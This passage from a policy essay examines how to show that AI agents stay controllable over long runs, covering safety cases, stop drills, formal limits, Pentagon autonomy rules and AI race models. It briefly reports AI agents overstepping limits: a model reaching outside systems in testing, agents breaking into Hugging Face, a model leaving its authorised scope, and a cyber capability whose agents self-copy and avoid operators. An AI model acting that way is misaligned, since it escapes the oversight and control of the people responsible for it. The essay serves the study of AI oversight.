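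| Supply software | Spending and order size | All orders pass through one checkpoint | Whether a unit still needs the supplies |

Proof is strongest where engineers can express the limit as a number and enforce it with equipment that the AI can't change. It is weakest where harm depends on what people's actions mean. Whether someone is a combatant depends on what they are doing and whether they are trying to surrender, so two people with the same rifle may have different legal status. Engineers could prove that a drone never fires unless its recognition software is 99% confident, but the software could still misidentify someone at that confidence level.

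*Grading the Graders* (2026) similarly argues that a checker can be complete within a bounded set of formal rules, but that claims about the open world need evidence no set of rules can fully supply. A proof can therefore limit where an armed drone makes mistakes, but it can't show that the drone chose the right target.

The wording of a requirement also affects what a checker can confirm. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a system meets by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. For example, a rule could require a drone's software to get a commander's signed approval before it arms the weapon. A checker can confirm the signature, but not whether the commander had time to think.

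The clearest guarantees for agents built on language models come from the software around the model. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) warns that if an agent has unrestricted use of a general-purpose programming language, no method can reliably predict its behaviour by analysing the programs it writes. Designers can avoid this problem by restricting what the agent can do.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts provable limits on agents to protect them from malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. Another processes the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules. In a set of test tasks, the protected agent completed 77% with provable security,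 while an unprotected one completed 84%.

The guarantee covers how instructions and data move through the system, not whether the plan is wise or the model has interpreted the request correctly. An operator could use a similar design to ensure that instructions in a supplier's email can't make the agent redirect a shipment. If the email contains a false delivery date, the agent may still rely on it, and the operator would need to test the system to find out how often that happens.

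## Putting the evidence before an independent approver

Long-run measurements, stop drills, failure-free hours and proofs each give partial evidence that a system stays controllable, so someone has to decide whether together they justify using it. In nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, engineers often present such evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

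A safety case for control has four parts. The claim is a statement of what people can control, for how long and in what conditions. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The evidence is the tests, drills, records and proofs. The known gaps are whatever the evidence leaves out. If a case lists no gaps, whoever wrote it probably did not look for any.

A badly made safety case can be worse than none. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had left some 40% of the hazards open. The Ministry of Defence had hired an independent adviser, which failed to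 catch these faults.

To be independent, the approver needs the raw logs, enough expertise to interpret them, the power to refuse approval, and an income that doesn't depend on granting it. Being a separate company isn't enough. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that agrees with them. One remedy is to make it the approver's job to try to refute the safety case.

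### A 72-hour case for a power-scheduling agent

Suppose a utility wants an agent to decide when 40 large batteries charge and when they feed power back to the grid. The claim could read: "Version 3.2, with permission to schedule these 40 batteries and nothing else, stays controllable for runs of up to 72 hours at this utility, with two trained operators on shift. At most one run in 100 involves a loss of control."

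The table sets out the rest of the case with invented evidence. With whole runs as the unit, as for the 14-day role earlier, 299 clean runs support the figure of one in 100 with 95% confidence. Those runs total 21,528 hours, which 100 simulated copies could complete in nine days.

| Part of the claim | Argument | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows instructions for 72 hours | Problems that build up over three days would appear in runs of that length | 299 simulated runs without a loss of control | The simulator uses only five years of weather |
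| Operators can stop it in time | The slowest drill was faster than the quickest irreversible harm | 40 unannounced drills late in a run; the slowest took 14 minutes, against a limit of 20 | No drill took place during a real storm |
| It can't overload a power line | A verified monitor rejects schedules outside fixed limits | A proof, and tests of the meters | The proof assumes that every command passes through the monitor |
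| Staff would notice a failure | Testers planted faults without warning | Staff found 38 of 40 | Both missed faults came at a change of shift |
| The utility will use what the testers tested | The model, tools, permissions and instructions are identical | Matching digital signatures | The battery maker can update its own software |

Suppose the approver inspects the control room and finds that the agent also has a password for the battery maker's maintenance website. Technicians gave the agent this password so it could read fault codes, but the same login can change charge levels.

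That one password invalidates the case. The monitor no longer receives every command, so the proof doesn't apply. In the drills, the operators stopped the agent only through the main control system, so the drills don't show that they would stop changes made on the website. The simulator had no such website, so the 299 clean runs came from a system with fewer permissions.

If each of those three pieces of evidence had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only once in 8,000 cases. But they share an assumption about how the agent reaches the batteries. If that assumption is wrong, all three fail, and adding more simulated runs would not have prevented this.

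Narrowing an agent's role is often much easier than extending the evidence to cover it. The utility can repair its case with little work by removing the password, checking that the agent can't get another, and repeating some of the drills. To let the agent keep the password, the utility has to add the website to the simulator and repeat the long runs.

A timer outside the agent should end each run at 72 hours, and the next run should start without the agent's old notes unless the test runs also carried notes over. Otherwise the utility could keep each of ten consecutive runs within the limit while the agent's notes accumulated for a month.

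### Widening permissions in stages

Even a good simulator leaves out things that happen on a live grid, so the approver could first approve the agent for a small part of the role and extend the approval as its record grows. The table shows one possible plan for a single agent. The fourth column uses the rule of three at 95% confidence and assumes a constant hazard.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Failure-free hours before the next stage | Failure rate that a clean record rules out | Shortest time |
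|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Propose schedules that operators enter by hand | 720 | More than one per 240 hours | 30 days |
| Limited control | Schedule 4 batteries | 3,000 | More than one per 1,000 hours | 125 days |
| Wider control | Schedule 20 batteries | 9,000 | More than one per 3,000 hours | 375 days |
| Full role | Schedule all 40 | None; monitoring continues | | |

The hours rise with the number of batteries because a failure can do more damage at each later stage. Hours in the advice stage can show that the schedules were sensible, but they provide little evidence of whether the agent obeys a stop order, because it is not yet running anything it could be told to stop. The count therefore starts again when the agent gets direct control.

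The plan takes at least 530 days, and the record at the end is still compatible with about three losses of control a year. The utility could accept this only if the monitor and the operators limit the harm from each one. Staged deployment mainly limits the harm from early failures. For a weapon, the early stages should take place on a range with inert ammunition, because a live first stage could kill someone.

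The utility and the approver should also agree in advance what ends a stage. Permission could lapse if:

- the agent acts outside its permissions, even harmlessly;
- it fails to carry out a correction within ten minutes;
- a stop drill takes longer than the 20-minute limit;
- the logs or alarms stop working while the agent is running;
- anyone changes the model, its tools or its standing instructions.

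Any operator on shift should be able to withdraw permission at once, but only the approver should restore it. After a repair, the count of hours normally starts again. The utility must also keep enough staff who can schedule the batteries by hand, because staff may be out of practice after two years of relying on the agent.

Army Cyber Command takes a similar approach when it moves agents from a closed test environment to its live network. It hasn't said publicly how many hours an agent must complete before it gets wider permissions, so outsiders can't tell whether the command bases each step on the evidence or on the timetable.

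### Safety cases during training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue, which would place the decision before any customer has the model. The company had reason to want review that early. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was already tightening network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test. It also reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

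Unlike the utility's case, a training case has to show that the developer can contain a model on its own computers while the model's abilities are still growing. The model changes during training, so a case approved in the first week may be wrong by the sixth, and the developer would have to renew it at set points. A utility could reuse some of the evidence about how the finished model behaves, but not the conclusion, because the developer never tested the utility's batteries, alarms or staff.

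Who judges the case also matters, because a company reviewing its own argument has a costly training run that depends on the outcome. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such a law could give the decision to someone outside the company.

### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

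The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out the most detailed official review of autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must do so before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

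Before fielding, these officials have to verify that:

- tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, have assessed the weapon's reliability;
- operators understand the controls, can see the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data and the way troops use it;
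- lawyers have completed a legal review.

This covers much of what a safety case for control needs. But the directive doesn't set a number of test hours, a minimum run length or a maximum failure rate. Its rule about time requires the weapon to finish each engagement within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or to break off or ask the operator for new input. An armed vessel on a three-week Pacific crossing could satisfy that rule in every engagement even if no one had tested how it behaves after 20 days at sea.

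Even the rule about engagements is ambiguous. Weapons that attack only targets or "specific target groups" an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous and don't need senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area, since the operator's choice of target is out of date. A limit on the time between selection and attack would settle many such cases.

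Some weapons can do more than their official category suggests. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but that troops have used them with an operator making the final decision. A change in procedure could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon with no change to its hardware. The directive forbids commanders from making that change without approval, but an approver would want the software to enforce the limit as well.

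Some weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision are also exempt from senior review. A Patriot battery like those that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 would probably be exempt when it protects a base. The exemption is understandable because these weapons are old and troops need them urgently, but supervision doesn't seem to have made the Patriots safe. Exempt weapons still have to go through ordinary testing.

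Other systems fall outside the directive. It excludes unarmed platforms, so the Army's resupply boats don't need this review, however long they run. It also excludes mines, which are left unsupervised longer than any other weapon. Cyber capabilities are excluded too, so ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would copy themselves and avoid contact with their operators, would need neither the senior approvals nor the tests. All these systems are still subject to other military and legal rules, but not to the review most directly concerned with autonomy.

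CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* finds another gap in how people apply the directive. Officials still think of drones and munitions, but the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once may soon make the lethal decision. CSIS would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it sits in a munition or commands one. Projects such as Agent Network would then be subject to the review if their agents gained that power. CSIS also suggests covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That is probably too broad, because it could include an agent that schedules ammunition deliveries, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't review every logistics tool.

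A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This requirement is hard to apply because twenty software updates may each seem minor but add up to a substantial change. An approver could catch this by comparing every update with the version that officials approved rather than with the previous version.

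### Waivers and a revision without a public text

The U.S. deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified, but the secretary can add a classified annex.

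Congress thus asks how long the Pentagon will go without a review, but not how long the weapon will operate unattended. The notice can arrive after the weapon has been in use for a month, so Congress can use it to question a decision but not to prevent it. The duty to notify Congress extends to any successor to the directive, so reissuing the directive under a new number doesn't end it.

President Trump ordered such a revision on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. No revised text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it. Until a new version appears, an assessor has to work from the 2023 text.

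NSPM-11 does show what the president wants the revision to reflect. All AI that national security agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition does not require the correction to come before irreversible harm, or the ability to last as long as the run. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could add the missing time requirements if they included full-length runs, but the agencies may keep them classified.

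Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off their equipment in the middle of a war, and it would help to keep the tested version in service. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model the Army uses may have to persuade the Army to act, whereas OpenAI's staff could shut down copies of their own model after the attack on Hugging Face. Contracts should therefore name the officer who receives such a warning and can stop the system.

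The revision worries some senators. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast, and asked Hegseth what the department was considering. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's published text doesn't support this. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and defines an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further human input.

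Congress may write some of the rules itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had backed such a bill. According to NOTUS, the bill would put some of the directive's testing requirements into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. It would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, a term the bill doesn't define. Incident reports would be especially useful to an approver, who could compare failures in service with those the tests predicted.

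### The people who check the tests

The officials who sign the approvals depend on other people to examine the tests. For major programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does this. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than the armed services would judge their weapons. The directive makes the office responsible for standards of realistic testing and for deciding whether the weapons it oversees have met them.

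In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46. He said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The office oversaw more than 200 programmes, leaving it with fewer than one person for every four programmes. Some of its work may well have been redundant, but autonomous systems need longer tests and new ones after many software updates, and the cut came just before the Pentagon began a large expansion of autonomy.

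The office that promotes responsible AI has a similar shortage. According to KJZZ, GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the understaffing but found that the department was unlikely to fill the vacant posts. Project officials had told GAO that better access to such expertise would help them.

Testing may also become less independent of the people who want the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a joint task force responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate committee's proposed robotics command would also have its own operational test authority. Combining these jobs lets testers learn quickly from troops, but it puts one commander in charge of both finding faults and meeting the schedule. A team outside the command should at least be able to see the raw data and order its own stop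 drills.

Approvers also have less time to ask for more tests. For counter-drone systems, Hegseth ordered interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk, and barred repeat safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Interim approval can be a sound first stage if it has an end date and a required number of failure-free hours, but otherwise it is just approval based on less evidence.

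### Critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and design it to keep logs automatically and to halt in a safe state when a person interrupts it. Operators must monitor its performance. The provider must report an incident within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

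These duties come close to a service-life requirement, since the system has to perform consistently throughout its life cycle. But the act doesn't specify a run length or number of testing hours, so a provider could comply without ever testing a run as long as the intended one.

The act also doesn't require an independent approver for critical infrastructure. Providers check their own compliance through an internal procedure. The battery agent might not count as high-risk, because the act's explanatory text describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, whereas scheduling power is part of its ordinary operation. National energy regulators may have stricter rules, and a careful utility would hire an outside assessor anyway.

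The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. As adopted in 2024, the act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Utilities that install agents before the deadline could therefore avoid the rules for years. The act does not cover military systems.

### Driverless vehicles

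Rules for driverless vehicles come closest to asking for a stated amount of evidence, though they differ widely.

| Place | Who decides | What the rules ask for |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles; regulators can investigate and order recalls | Compliance with vehicle standards; no approval before sale |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles | Separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use |
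| European Union | A national type-approval authority | Evidence of safety, with 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation as an indicative benchmark |
| Great Britain | The government, under an act of 2024 | Driving at least as safe as that of careful and competent people |

In 2025 California's regulator proposed minimum distances of 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks at each stage of testing. At 25 mph, 50,000 miles takes 2,000 hours. If a car drove that far without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate under the rule of three would be 0.0015 per hour, which is 15,000 times the European benchmark for deaths. The two rates count different events, since most failures kill nobody, but the comparison shows that testing over California's distances could reveal a poor system early without proving that a good one is safe.

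Nobody could demonstrate the European figure by test-driving before sale either, because that would take 30 million hours without a death. A manufacturer has to combine several kinds of evidence into an argument that the car meets the figure, which is in effect a safety case.

California's main strength is that its regulator can withdraw part of a permission. In November 2026 it banned Waymo from freeways but not from city streets, removing the stage that had gone wrong, as the plan for the battery agent would require. No comparable public authority could withdraw a military agent's permission for one task and leave its other permissions in place.

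### Geneva and the US–China understanding

International rules are further behind. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, and the UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous ones by 2026, as Just Security recounts. In Geneva in November 2026, the convention's members instead agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a strong text.

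The mandate gives governments a chance to put duration into the rules, though it doesn't yet oblige any army to test anything. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits on how long, how widely and on what scale armed forces use autonomous weapons. A limit on duration would be easier to check than a general duty of human control, because inspectors could compare a weapon's timer and logs with the permitted period. Armies would probably resist any single time limit, since a reasonable one for a drone over a town is far too short for a vessel in the open ocean.

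The United States and China have reportedly also reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. There is no published text, so nobody can tell whether it covers only nuclear weapons or all uses of force, whether "involvement" means approving each strike or setting limits beforehand, or whether either side has promised to test anything. The understanding may reduce the risk of a crisis between the two governments, but an approver can't cite it as evidence about a particular system.

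### Whether AI faces weaker thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argued in 2025 that AI has to meet a lower standard than other safety-critical technology. Nuclear regulators and defence engineers developed thresholds for acceptable risk over decades, and engineers have to show that their systems meet them. Governments have not agreed on such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set the terms themselves, replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones and using talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify faster military adoption. Khlaaf and West want AI models in defence and infrastructure to meet the thresholds that already apply there.

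Defenders of the present system reply that weapons with AI already undergo legal reviews and realistic tests, and that commanders answer for their use. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that it was designed to adapt to new technology. He is not very worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he wants Congress to protect the role of human judgment. Just Security likewise calls for sharper definitions in the directive rather than an overhaul.

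The reply has some merit for weapons. Directive 3000.09 applies a long-standing military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, to autonomous weapons. When software controls dangerous hardware by itself and a failure could be catastrophic, the standard calls for developers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test safety in depth. On paper, then, the safety tests for autonomous weapons are at least as strict as those for missiles.

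Khlaaf and West are more convincing about what happens when engineers try to apply such a standard to a large AI model. Reading a language model's code reveals little about its behaviour, so officials have to keep the model away from the dangerous hardware, put a verified limit between the two, or accept the risk. If they accept it, the threshold can fall without anyone changing a rule. The directive calls for failures to be kept to "acceptable levels" and lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the Pentagon's research priorities, but it sets none.

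Horowitz's trust in the military also concerns reliability rather than control. Commanders have strong reason to reject a drone that misses its targets, but less reason to spend weeks testing whether an accurate one still obeys a recall order on the twelfth day. Existing review doesn't cover cyber agents, unarmed logistics vehicles or much of the software that advises commanders. For these systems, the Pentagon could start by requiring a written safety case whose claim has a time limit, and by naming someone outside the programme who can reject it.

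## Weighing the pressure to adopt early and the case that it is overstated

An approver who rejects a safety case has to do so while other people want the system in use. Critics claim that organisations adopt AI early because they fear falling behind. Even if that claim is wrong, it could still be true that nobody has shown these systems stay controllable over long periods. For example, evidence that buyers are patient would not show that an agent obeys recall orders.

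### The Pentagon's January strategy

The clearest evidence of pressure to adopt early comes from a buyer, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. In a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the department told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memo doesn't define "imperfect alignment" or estimate either risk. It also doesn't distinguish alignment from control, although a commander could accept an imperfectly aligned system and still insist that it obey a recall order.

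Several orders in the memo turn this preference into routine:

- The chief digital and AI office must measure how quickly seven flagship projects deploy their systems, and report the results every month.
- The office must arrange for the newest AI models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, which becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that don't come from statute.
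- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources.

The 30-day rule leaves little time for long tests. For a 14-day role, 150 copies of a software agent could complete 300 full-length runs in 28 days, just enough for the one-in-100 standard. But testers would have only two days left to set up the runs, read the logs and repair any fault. They couldn't test a 60-day role unless the developer gave them the model before its release.

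The board's power is also hard to interpret. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the memo's wording might allow the board to waive parts of it. The memo doesn't explain how such a power would fit with the deputy secretary's power to waive senior review.

Hegseth presented the strategy in a speech at SpaceX on January 12 (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). He listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where barriers "are now treated as operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). This could mean that testing is itself a barrier, in which case removing it would leave less evidence. It could also mean that something such as a shortage of test ranges holds testing up, in which case adding ranges would produce evidence sooner. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's operational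 test office by half eight months before the speech, which favours the first reading.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. This is overstated, because the strategy memo also calls for measures of "mission impact" and ties future funding to them. But a system could score well on speed, use and mission impact even if no one had ever ordered it to stop.

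In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets two U.S. presidential directives from June 2026, including NSPM-11, as a shift toward caution, though he notes that faster adoption is a stated aim of both.

### A memo that makes delay a risk

On September 28, 2026, Hegseth applied similar reasoning to equipment that detects and brings down drones, in a memo that requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and a requester who gets no answer within 30 days must notify Hegseth's office. Under a corrected copy dated November 5, officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

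The memo keeps the safety and legal reviews but speeds them up. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, says lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. It adds that the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and that a delivery counts as a success only if operators can use the equipment lawfully and safely.

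This is a better rule than the one in the January strategy, because it requires officials to compare two risks without presuming which is larger. The threat is also immediate, since drones may attack an unprotected base during any extra month of review.

But the paperwork favours approval. An official who refuses has to sign an explanation and send it to a task force, while accounts of the memo mention no such duty for one who approves. Someone with doubts about how a system will behave late in a long run may therefore find it easier to approve it than to object. The Pentagon could balance this by requiring whoever approves a system to sign a list of the conditions that the tests left out.

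Haste can also harm people who had no part in the decision. In February 2026, US border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, fired a borrowed military laser at metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartel drones. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article, recounts that nobody had coordinated the laser's use with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. People made this mistake, so it isn't evidence about autonomous weapons, but an autonomous laser on the same base could make the same mistake faster and more often.

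### Two developers in a race

Developers may cut safety even when they would all prefer a slower race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this happens. Each developer has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

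Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A developer whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two developers who both choose safety s and know nothing about either's capability. One of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ.
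- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. That costs it ε/2.

The developer keeps cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(2e), or 1 if that is smaller.

If μ and e are both 1, each developer settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Neither developer wants this outcome. If both started with full safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.50. A developer that cut its own safety to 0.8 would win 68% of the time and expect 0.54, which gives its rival reason to cut as well. When both reach 0.5, each expects only 0.25. A developer that then returned to full safety alone would do even worse, winning one race in eight and expecting about 0.13.

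Less enmity makes the race safer. If e falls to 0.5, both developers choose full safety. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. When developers know nothing about one another's capability and μ = e = 1, going from two developers to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

The model fits AI companies chasing a single large prize better than it fits most buyers. A haulier that adopts driverless trucks a year after its competitor can still find customers. An army bears much of the harm when its own supply vessel goes wrong, so it has a reason to be careful that the model leaves out. But competition among developers may still hurry buyers. If companies release AI models quickly and the Pentagon has to install each one within 30 days, the race among the companies sets the Pentagon's timetable for testing.

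*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race among three AI companies. Each company gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In the model's main case, the companies go through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule binding all three would lengthen that stage to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the 75% comes from another group's worked example and Gan chose the settings so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research.

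Gan's policy conclusions matter more than the percentages. In the model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

Selfish companies may still slow down if they think the danger is great enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, either racing or restraint can last when it is intermediate, and only restraint can last when it is high. The firms in this model know the risk, but real firms have to guess. If they underestimate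 it, they may race when an accurate estimate would have made them stop.

Theorists disagree about whether secrecy makes a technology race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that developers take the fewest risks when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information about rivals has two opposing effects, and that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them. These models therefore give little support for keeping test results secret on safety grounds.

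Experiments with people offer some support for the race argument. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. They chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

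The researchers' planned tests did not support their predictions that the level of risk and the players' attitudes to risk would affect the players' choices. They found the effects of rivalry in later, exploratory analysis, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on those effects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a future race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. This is plausible, but no experiment has shown that officials would accept such a risk.

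### Announcements and actual use

Sceptics reply that organisations are adopting AI much more slowly than their leaders' talk suggests. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. US Census surveys cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) show a slower rise across all firms, from 18% using AI to 22% in eight months.

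The Pentagon has a similar gap. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the January memo is the department's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years and repeats a four-year-old goal for sharing data. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, says the department has historically used too little AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that moving the department's AI office into its research branch could slow adoption.

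This evidence weakens the claim about pressure, because an organisation that feels pressure to hurry may still move slowly, but it doesn't show that the pressure is absent. Someone who has issued three strategies in four years to speed up adoption and still sees little use may push harder the fourth time. The surveys also count firms but don't record what their agents are allowed to do. One utility that lets an agent open circuit breakers matters more for control than a thousand companies that use agents to write reports. The surveys don't address the missing evidence either.

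Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly through safety-critical work because mistakes have serious consequences and organisations and regulators can change only as fast as people adapt. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms.

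The example supports their point that success in a developer's test doesn't guarantee success in use. But many hospitals had already installed the tool when outside researchers discovered how poorly it worked, so this safety-critical sector adopted it before checking it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against the claim about pressure where regulators and cautious managers can hold a system back. The January strategy directs officials to remove many of those obstacles. Even where adoption is slow, somebody still has to use the extra time to test whether systems stay controllable.

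### When developers stopped

AI companies have sometimes stopped work despite competitive pressure. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took a two-week pause from reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

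In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI shelved a flagship model even though doing so gave rivals an obvious chance to gain ground. This is the best evidence that competitive pressure has limits, and it fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms hold back when the danger looks serious enough.

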